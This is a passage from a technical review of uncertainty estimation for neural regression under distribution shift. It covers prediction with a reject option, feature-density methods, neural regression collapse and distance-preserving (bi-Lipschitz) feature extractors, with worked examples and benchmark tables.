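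Zaoui and Dombry (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, use unlabelled data to set the rejection rate, without assuming a particular distribution. With unlabelled images from a new hospital, such a procedure could limit how many cases doctors have to review, but it could not ensure that the remaining intervals were correct.

### Why wider intervals would miss the same images

If the system gave every rejected image an infinitely wide interval instead of withholding the prediction, all of those intervals would contain their targets, and total coverage would be $rA + (1 - r)$. This is 63% for the nuclei, 82% for the ventricles, 85% for both skin lesions and buildings, 86% for wealth and 89% for brain tumours. Even unlimited widening below the density threshold would therefore leave all six real datasets short of 90%, because too many intervals miss their targets on images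 above the threshold.

Density-Regression has no threshold, so it could also widen intervals for accepted images whose density is somewhat low. For the accepted nuclei images, intervals would have to be about twice as wide to reach 90% coverage, if the errors are roughly Gaussian. If these images have the same densities as familiar ones, scaling by density cannot provide the extra width. If their densities are slightly lower, scaling can provide some of it, but familiar images with equally low density would get wider intervals too. The benchmark does not report densities within the accepted range, so it does not show how much scaling would help.

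Density-Regression also faces a difficulty on the nuclei images because it multiplies the noise estimate, which probably fell on images from the new hospitals. The density scaling would have to offset this fall before it could widen the intervals.

### Rejecting wide intervals

Using the predicted variance as the score means rejecting the widest intervals. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, evaluated this on 18 tabular datasets without a deliberate shift. Width predicted large errors in the point prediction fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, but it was worse than guessing at identifying intervals that missed their target, with an area of 0.38. A wide interval is more likely to contain the target, so rejecting by width tends to discard correct intervals.

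Coverage also fell on the ventricle images, from 80% to 76%, when the Gaussian ensemble rejected inputs on which its members disagreed. By the formula above, the intervals were correct for 87% of the rejected images.

Rubi and Katz instead train the network to abstain, using two additional outputs called gates. One learns to reject inputs whose intervals are likely to miss the true value, and the other learns to reject inputs whose point estimates are likely to be poor. The system returns a prediction only if both gates accept the input. For the same predictor, a learned gate had a better interval score than rejection by interval width on all 18 datasets and closed a median of 87% of the gap to an ideal selector. But the gates learn only from training inputs, so they may be no more reliable than a predicted variance on unfamiliar inputs.

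Abstention can also become so frequent that the system is of little use. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, only weighted conformalised quantile regression can abstain. It sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data, using a density ratio to give more weight to errors on inputs that resemble the new ones. If there are too few such inputs, the interval becomes infinite, which counts as abstaining.

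On the most severe shifts, this method kept coverage close to 95% on the points it answered, but it abstained on 85% of points on average. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, it abstained on 98%. Using the exact density ratio did not reduce the abstentions, so they were caused by a lack of relevant data, not a poor estimate of the ratio. Even then, the method covered only 67% of the few concrete samples it answered. In the other two datasets, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the target had changed. The method abstained on only about half of those points because a density ratio over inputs cannot detect such a change.

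### Newer methods without a feature density

Several recent methods are designed to make uncertainty respond to unfamiliar inputs without fitting a density to the features. Haq (2026), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, uses small auxiliary networks that map each input to a Gaussian distribution over the main network's weights. The system draws 100 sets of weights, makes a prediction with each, and uses the spread of the predictions as its variance. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty for weight distributions that differ from a fixed prior, and both terms are computed only on training inputs.

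Haq tested the method on three simple curves and three tabular datasets, using models with about 1,000 parameters each. In the tabular tests, the middle 60% of one feature's range counted as familiar and the extremes as unfamiliar. The predictive variance often rose steeply on the unfamiliar inputs. Haq describes the method as well calibrated on smooth shifts because the reported squared error rose about one for one with the variance.

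However, the way Haq calculates that error builds in much of the agreement. For each input, it is the average squared error of the $K$ sampled predictions $y^{(k)}$, not the squared error of their mean $\hat\mu$. The two are related by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(y^{(k)}-y\big)^2 = (\hat\mu-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(y^{(k)}-\hat\mu\big)^2$$

The last term is the predicted variance, so a slope of 1 means that the error of the mean does not rise with the variance. If the variance matched the squared error of the mean, the slope would be 2.

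On the airfoil noise data, one version of the method had a slope of 1.00. Between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, its reported error, which includes the variance, rose by 28.8 and its variance by 28.5, in units where the training targets have a variance of 1. The squared error of the mean rose by only about 0.3, so the added variance was nearly 100 times too large. The deep ensemble's variance barely changed while its squared error rose by 0.8, but each of its ten members had trained for only a tenth of the epochs. On the power plant data, the slope closest to 2 was 1.75, from an ordinary Bayesian network whose weight distribution does not depend on the input.

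Neuron activation coverage is closer to density estimation. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) adapt it from classification to regression for already trained networks in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*. They multiply each neuron's output by a gradient that measures how strongly the neuron pushes the prediction away from the average prediction, then record how often each resulting value occurs on familiar data. An input that produces many rare values gets a high uncertainty score. Using a separate histogram for each neuron avoids fitting a high-dimensional density over all the features, but it ignores unusual combinations of common values.

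On ten tabular datasets, Franke and colleagues created unfamiliar inputs by shifting every feature by about four standard deviations. Their score had the highest correlation with the familiar/unfamiliar label on six datasets, ahead of MC dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. However, they had tuned the score on the same kind of artificial shift, and a shift this large in every feature is easy to detect. On familiar data, the score had the lowest correlation with the actual errors on seven of the ten datasets. It also does not give a prediction interval, so an engineer would still have to decide how much to widen the interval as the score rises.

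*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* proposes learning which shifts matter. Its method, VIDS, draws many small samples from the training data. These samples differ from the full set by chance, and VIDS trains a distribution over the final layer's weights to work well on all of them. This distribution depends on the test input, so the uncertainty can vary between inputs.

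In a synthetic test where the noise grew with the input, only VIDS, of the four methods, reproduced the correct pattern of variance beyond the training range. On real regression data, the paper reports only prediction error, so we don't know whether the method's intervals would cover the targets on that data.

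## What the features must preserve

Scaling the variance by feature density works only if the inputs the model will predict poorly have features in regions where training features are sparse. The nuclei images from other hospitals violated this assumption, because their feature density barely fell. Whether the assumption holds depends on how much information about the input the features retain, and ordinary training tends to discard whatever is not needed to predict the training targets.

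### A shift that the features leave out

Suppose the target is $y = 10x_1 + 10x_2 + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 3. In the training data, $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1, but $x_2$ stays within about 0.01 of zero, so it moves the target by only about 0.1. A network can therefore use the single feature $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and predict $10x_1$. Ignoring $x_2$ raises the mean squared error from 9 to just 9.01.

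In deployment, $x_2$ rises to 3 and $x_1$ behaves as before. Every prediction is now about 30 too low, or ten predicted standard deviations. The feature is still $x_1$, so its density is the same as in training and Density-Regression returns the same intervals. A better density model would not help, because the feature's true density has not changed. NatPN's pseudo-count would fail in the same way, as would any score computed from $z$.

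The training data show that the effect of $x_2$ is uncertain. With 1,000 examples, a linear regression on both inputs would estimate the coefficient of $x_2$ with a standard error of about 9.5, too large to distinguish a coefficient of 10 from 0. At $x_2 = 3$, this uncertainty alone gives the prediction a standard deviation of about 28, which is close to the error. It is lost when the extractor drops $x_2$.

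Feature collapse occurs when an extractor maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows it with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained classifier mapped the whole plane nearly onto a single line, and a point far from both clusters landed among the features of one class. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* gives feature collapse as a possible reason why earlier methods based on feature distance or density had not matched deep ensembles.

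### Neural regression collapse

Regression networks have their own version. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, studied networks that predict $n$ targets with a linear last layer, and found three properties late in training:

- The penultimate features concentrate in the subspace of their first $n$ principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
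- They also concentrate in the subspace spanned by the $n$ weight vectors of the last layer.
- The lengths of these weight vectors and the angles between them follow from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the targets. If $W$ is the weight matrix, $WW^\top$ becomes proportional to $\Sigma^{1/2} - \gamma^{1/2} I$ for some constant $\gamma$.

They measure the first two properties by scaling each feature vector to length 1 and averaging the squared distances from the subspace. This average approached zero on all six of their datasets. Three contain the movements of simulated robots, two come from a driving simulator, and the last, UTKFace, has about 25,000 photographs of faces labelled by age. The robot networks had 256 penultimate features and two or three targets. The age data and one of the driving datasets had a single target, so their features approached a line.

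The cause is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that most engineers add to the loss to reduce overfitting. Without it, Andriopoulos and colleagues found no collapse, but a small amount was enough to produce one. They explain this with a simplified model that ignores the extractor and lets the optimiser choose every feature vector $z_i$ freely. For one target, it minimises

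$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w^\top z_i + b - y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda_z}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|z_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_w}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Any part of $z_i$ at right angles to $w$ adds to the penalty and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the best solution sets it to zero. What remains is

$$z_i = k\,(y_i - \bar y)\,e$$

where $e$ is a unit vector along $w$, $\bar y$ is the average target and $k$ is a constant. This holds as long as $\lambda_w\lambda_z$ is smaller than the variance of the targets. With stronger penalties, all features and weights shrink to zero. With no penalties, the part at right angles to $w$ can be anything.

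The experiments and the theorem both concern squared error. A Gaussian head has a second output for the variance, so its features could keep a second direction.

### What a line does to the density

Andriopoulos and colleagues do not discuss feature densities. The consequences below are inferences from the geometry they describe, with illustrative numbers.

A feature's position on the line determines only the predicted value, so the feature density measures how common that prediction was in training. If an age network maps a photograph of a dog to the point for age 35, the photograph gets the same density as one of a typical 35-year-old. Density-Regression would widen the interval only for unusual predictions, including correct ones for 95-year-olds, who are rare in the training data.

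This could still work when a shift moves the predictions out of their usual range. In the cubic example, the training targets lie between about −64 and 64, so the prediction of 160 at $x = 6$ would have a low density even on a line. It would fail for an image from another hospital whose predicted value is within the usual range but wrong. In the rejection benchmark of Gustafsson and colleagues, detection was similarly good when the range of targets changed in synthetic images, but poor on the nuclei. Collapse may explain this, but their study predates the work on regression collapse and did not measure it.

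The density also overreacts to small movements away from the line. Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.01 across it. A departure of 0.1 along the line lowers a Gaussian log-density by at most 0.005 when it starts from the centre. The same departure across the line lowers it by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.01}\right)^2 = 50$$

nats. With $s(z)$ fixed, the predicted standard deviation grows by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Yet the last layer's weights also point along the line, so this departure would not change the prediction of the original network at all.

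Small departures in many directions also add up. A network with 512 features has 511 directions perpendicular to the line. If the spread in each is 10% larger on new data, the average log-density falls by about 54 nats. Adding a minimum variance to the density model can prevent this. Adding $0.1^2$ in every direction cuts the 50-nat penalty to 0.5, but the density then barely changes for a foreign input that does leave the line. The interval's width then depends largely on the chosen minimum, which is unrelated to the size of the errors.

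Complete collapse also violates the independent-rows condition in NatPN's Theorem 1. Within a region where a ReLU extractor is linear, the features are $Vx + a$, and if they lie on a line, every row of $V$ is a multiple of the same row. Charpentier and colleagues consider the condition realistic for trained networks whose output is not constant. But even a network that meets it can miss a shift. The extractor $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ has $V = (1\;\;0)$, whose only row is trivially independent. The feature density tends to zero when almost any input is scaled up, as the theorem states, but not when only $x_2$ grows.

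### How far the collapse extends

If the last layer's features have collapsed, fitting the density to the layer just before may not help, because that layer may have collapsed too. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) tested networks with eight layers and two standard image networks, and calculated the share of each layer's feature variance outside the top $t$ directions, where $t$ is the number of targets. This share was small in several of the last layers, and a linear function of the features in those layers predicted the target nearly as well as the whole network did.

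Rangamani and Unal's networks collapsed without extremely long training. Their ResNet-34 collapsed on the age data within 100 epochs (passes through the data), whereas Andriopoulos and colleagues trained on one robot dataset for 1.5 million.

Adding outputs does not necessarily preserve more feature directions. In one dataset, the four targets are measurements of the same graphics-processor program's running time. They are so strongly correlated that they carry about one dimension of information, and the features collapsed to one dimension instead of four. Training a network on several nearly equivalent targets would therefore do little to improve the feature density estimate.

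Weight decay was again necessary for collapse. On driving data with two targets, networks trained with less weight decay did not fully collapse and still had low training and test errors. Reducing weight decay is therefore an easy remedy to try first, but it may not be enough. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) found in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* that dropout and greater depth can also cause collapse when weight decay is mild or absent.

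Dong and colleagues also asked whether collapse harms accuracy. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the features, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe them even if they lie on a curved surface. For each feature vector, they measured the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its two nearest neighbours. If the features have intrinsic dimension $d$ and are locally uniform, the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so they could estimate $d$ from the observed ratios.

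Networks whose features had fewer dimensions than the targets made larger errors on both training and test data. In one collapsed network for a simulated running robot, the features had 3.6 dimensions and the targets 5.3. A smooth function cannot map a 3-dimensional surface onto a 5-dimensional one, so such a network cannot produce some of the targets. When the data was plentiful and clean, adding dimensions beyond the number in the targets kept reducing the test error. With few examples or noisy targets, the error was lowest when the features and targets had about the same number of dimensions.

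Rangamani and Unal view collapse more favourably, partly because their collapsed networks had only a small gap between training and test error. This does not contradict Dong and colleagues, since the gap can be small even when both errors are high.

With plenty of clean data, keeping more feature directions can improve accuracy as well as help produce a usable density. However, all eight datasets in the main experiments have at least two targets. A single target has only one dimension, so the features can collapse onto a line and lose everything a usable density depends on without making predictions on familiar inputs worse.

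### Preserving distances between inputs

The most studied remedy constrains the extractor so that different inputs keep different features. A map is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\,d(x,x') \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,d(x,x')$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs. The upper bound keeps a small change in the input from moving the features far. The lower bound rules out collapse. The extractor $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ violates it, because the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(0,3)$ are 3 apart and have the same feature. The gradient penalty in Density-Softmax does not supply a lower bound.

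Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, build on residual networks, whose blocks add a correction to their input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ per unit of distance, with $\alpha < 1$, it cannot cancel the change in $x$:

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \ge \|x-x'\| - \|g(x)-g(x')\| \ge (1-\alpha)\|x-x'\|$$

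A stack of $B$ such blocks therefore has $L_1 = (1-\alpha)^B$ and $L_2 = (1+\alpha)^B$. Spectral normalisation limits $\alpha$. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a limit $c$.

Their method, SNGP, uses these layers and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. As the features move away from those of the training data, the process's mean returns to zero and its variance rises to a preset maximum, much as NatPN returns to its prior.

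The guarantee is weak for a deep network. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, $L_1$ is 0.00024 and $L_2$ is 130, so two pairs of equally distant inputs could have feature distances that differ by a factor of more than 500,000. The proof also requires at least as many features as inputs. A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values and a Wide ResNet has 640 features, so some changes to the image cannot show up in the features. Liu and colleagues call strict preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable", because a tight limit pushes every block toward copying its input and leaves little capacity for learning the task.

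Practitioners therefore choose looser limits. The 2026 software library *probly* sets $c$ to 6 for SNGP. DUE, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, sets it to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Neither limit guarantees a positive $L_1$. DUE also normalises the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature during training. In ordinary networks these layers stretched some features up to about twelvefold, so a network can easily exceed the limit if only its other weights are constrained.

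### Does the constraint improve the uncertainty?

The strongest evidence for constraining the feature extractor comes from van Amersfoort and colleagues. They trained two older Gaussian-process methods on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the methods' uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. With an unconstrained extractor, one method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.498, no better than guessing, and the other had 0.876. With a constrained extractor, both reached about 0.96. But the unconstrained extractor was VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one was a Wide ResNet, so the change of architecture, rather than spectral normalisation, may explain some or all of the improvement.

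Liu and colleagues isolated the effects of spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process by adding each separately to the same network. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the last row, a language model has to recognise requests that a chatbot was not built to handle.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Plain network | Normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
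|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |

On the images, nearly all the improvement came from the Gaussian process. Adding normalisation on CIFAR-100 gained 0.011, about half the spread between training runs. On the chatbot requests, normalisation helped with either type of last layer. A July 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and credits its distance-preserving features, but the image results give little evidence that those features help.

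Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, set a harder test by asking whether the uncertainty separates correct from incorrect predictions as conditions gradually get worse. Their data included corrupted photographs and a driving simulator in which the sun sets and rain increases. In the simulator, the network classifies every pixel. The scores are again areas under the ROC curve. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* uses spectral normalisation and a Gaussian mixture over the features.

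| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

The feature density was worse at predicting errors than the plain classifier's probabilities every time, and in the simulator it was worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues conclude that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. The test is somewhat unfair to a pure density score, because some errors occur on familiar but ambiguous images, which should have a high density. Density-Regression might do better because it combines the density with a noise estimate. Still, these scores show that constraining the extractor does not by itself make density a good guide to errors.

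They also varied the strength of the constraint on rotated handwritten digits, and stronger constraints did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues suspect that the distance measure is the cause, since the straight-line distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how much their content differs. For example, moving an object slightly can change thousands of pixels.

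Evidence on regression is scarce. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on data from about 750 infants in a health programme, where the model predicts how much each child would benefit from treatment and refers uncertain cases to an expert. With covariate shift added, DUE referred half the cases, and its error on the rest was 1.05, compared with 1.63 when the referred cases were chosen at random. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 1.19 and 1.74. DUE's uncertainty picked out difficult cases at least as well as the ensemble's, but the researchers did not test a version without the constraint for comparison.

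A loose limit reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, DUE classified 95.6% of the images correctly and an ordinary Wide ResNet 96.2%. DUQ, an earlier method that penalises gradients that are too small or too large, reached 94.9% and took 3.5 times as long to run. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) also warns that some ways of enforcing the bounds make training slower and unstable.

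The drawbacks of bi-Lipschitz constraints may be greater under a shift. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that these constraints can improve the detection of unfamiliar data but make predictions on shifted data less accurate, and that the improvement in detection varied between datasets. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) presents a newer design that builds both bounds into the network, so engineers can set them directly. The trained network is then guaranteed to satisfy the bounds, but engineers must still choose a meaningful distance.

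### Earlier layers and fewer features

Rangamani and Unal's measurements suggest how to choose an earlier layer. An engineer can calculate the share of feature variance outside the top few directions in each layer, then fit the density at a layer before the first collapsed layer. In the two-input example, a layer that still contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would reveal the shift, because $x_2 = 3$ is 300 training standard deviations from its mean.

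Earlier layers also contain more detail irrelevant to the target, and often many more features, so ordinary variation in the log-density can hide a useful signal. A density over these features is also closer to a density over raw pixels, with the same risk of assigning high density to images unlike the training data.

NatPN uses 4 to 32 features, which keeps the ordinary variation in log-density manageable but gives the extractor fewer directions in which to separate unfamiliar inputs. For this reason, van Amersfoort and colleagues removed a 25-feature layer from an earlier method and used all 640 features of the Wide ResNet. However, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* reports that NatPN became numerically unstable with many features on one medical dataset, while DUE was less sensitive to the number of features.

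An engineer can also keep all the features during training and then project them onto their main principal components, which removes the 50-nat penalties for tiny departures. But if a network with one target has fully collapsed, the projection leaves only the position along the line, so the density is just a density of predicted values. Projection therefore helps only if the retained components contain information beyond the prediction.

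Another option is to train the features to retain more of the input. Postels and colleagues tested one such method, MIR, which adds a second network to reconstruct the input from the features. On the rotated digits, its uncertainty estimates improved as they strengthened the reconstruction requirement. In the driving simulator it scored 0.744, much better than *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* but still worse than the plain classifier.

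### When a change should be ignored

One objection is that a good extractor should discard irrelevant changes. If the true relation in the two-input example were $y = 10x_1 + \epsilon$, the shift in $x_2$ would not harm the predictions. $x_1$ would be the ideal feature, and widening the interval would only make the prediction less useful. Similarly, a network that estimates age should ignore the colour of the wall behind a face.

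The objection is sound when the training data show that a change is irrelevant. If the training photographs have walls of every colour and the errors are the same for all of them, there is evidence that colour doesn't matter. If every wall is white, there is no such evidence, and colour may be missing from the features only because the network could minimise the training loss without it. In the two-input example, the same extractor is harmless if the coefficient is zero and badly wrong if it is 10, and 1,000 training points cannot distinguish these cases.

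The features must preserve any input change whose effect on the target the training data leave uncertain. A lower bound on feature distances based on pixel distance is a crude substitute for this requirement, because it forces the features to respond to $x_2$ in both cases, and to wall colour even after thousands of examples have shown that colour is irrelevant.

Engineers can supply some of the missing evidence themselves. If they know that brightness should not affect a depth estimate, they can vary it artificially in the training images. For changes that might matter, they can alter held-out inputs one property at a time and check whether the log-density falls. This would detect the extractor that drops $x_2$, but only if they vary $x_2$.

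### When the inputs look the same

Better features cannot help if the relation between input and target changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, as when the cubic was raised by 50. A threshold that flags 5% of inputs before such a change still flags 5% afterwards, even with a perfect density model on features that keep every detail of the input.

Feature collapse can turn a detectable shift into this undetectable kind. For a given feature vector, the distribution of the target is an average over all the inputs that share it:

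$$p(y\mid z) = \int p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid z)\,dx$$

Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same but $p(x\mid z)$ can change. In the two-input example, the average target for a given $z$ moves from $10z$ to $10z + 30$, while $p(z)$ stays the same. The covariate shift in the inputs has changed the relation between features and target. This cannot happen if the features retain everything in the input that affects the target, in deployment as well as in training.

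If the network receives $x_2$, a different extractor or an earlier layer can reveal the shift, but no extractor can reveal it if $x_2$ was never recorded. For example, when a model predicts a machine's power use from its speed, the speed alone does not show that a bearing has worn out. Detecting such a change requires new targets. When the noise has a standard deviation of 3, one measured target is enough to expose an error of 30, but distinguishing an average error of 1 from zero at two standard errors takes about 36 targets.
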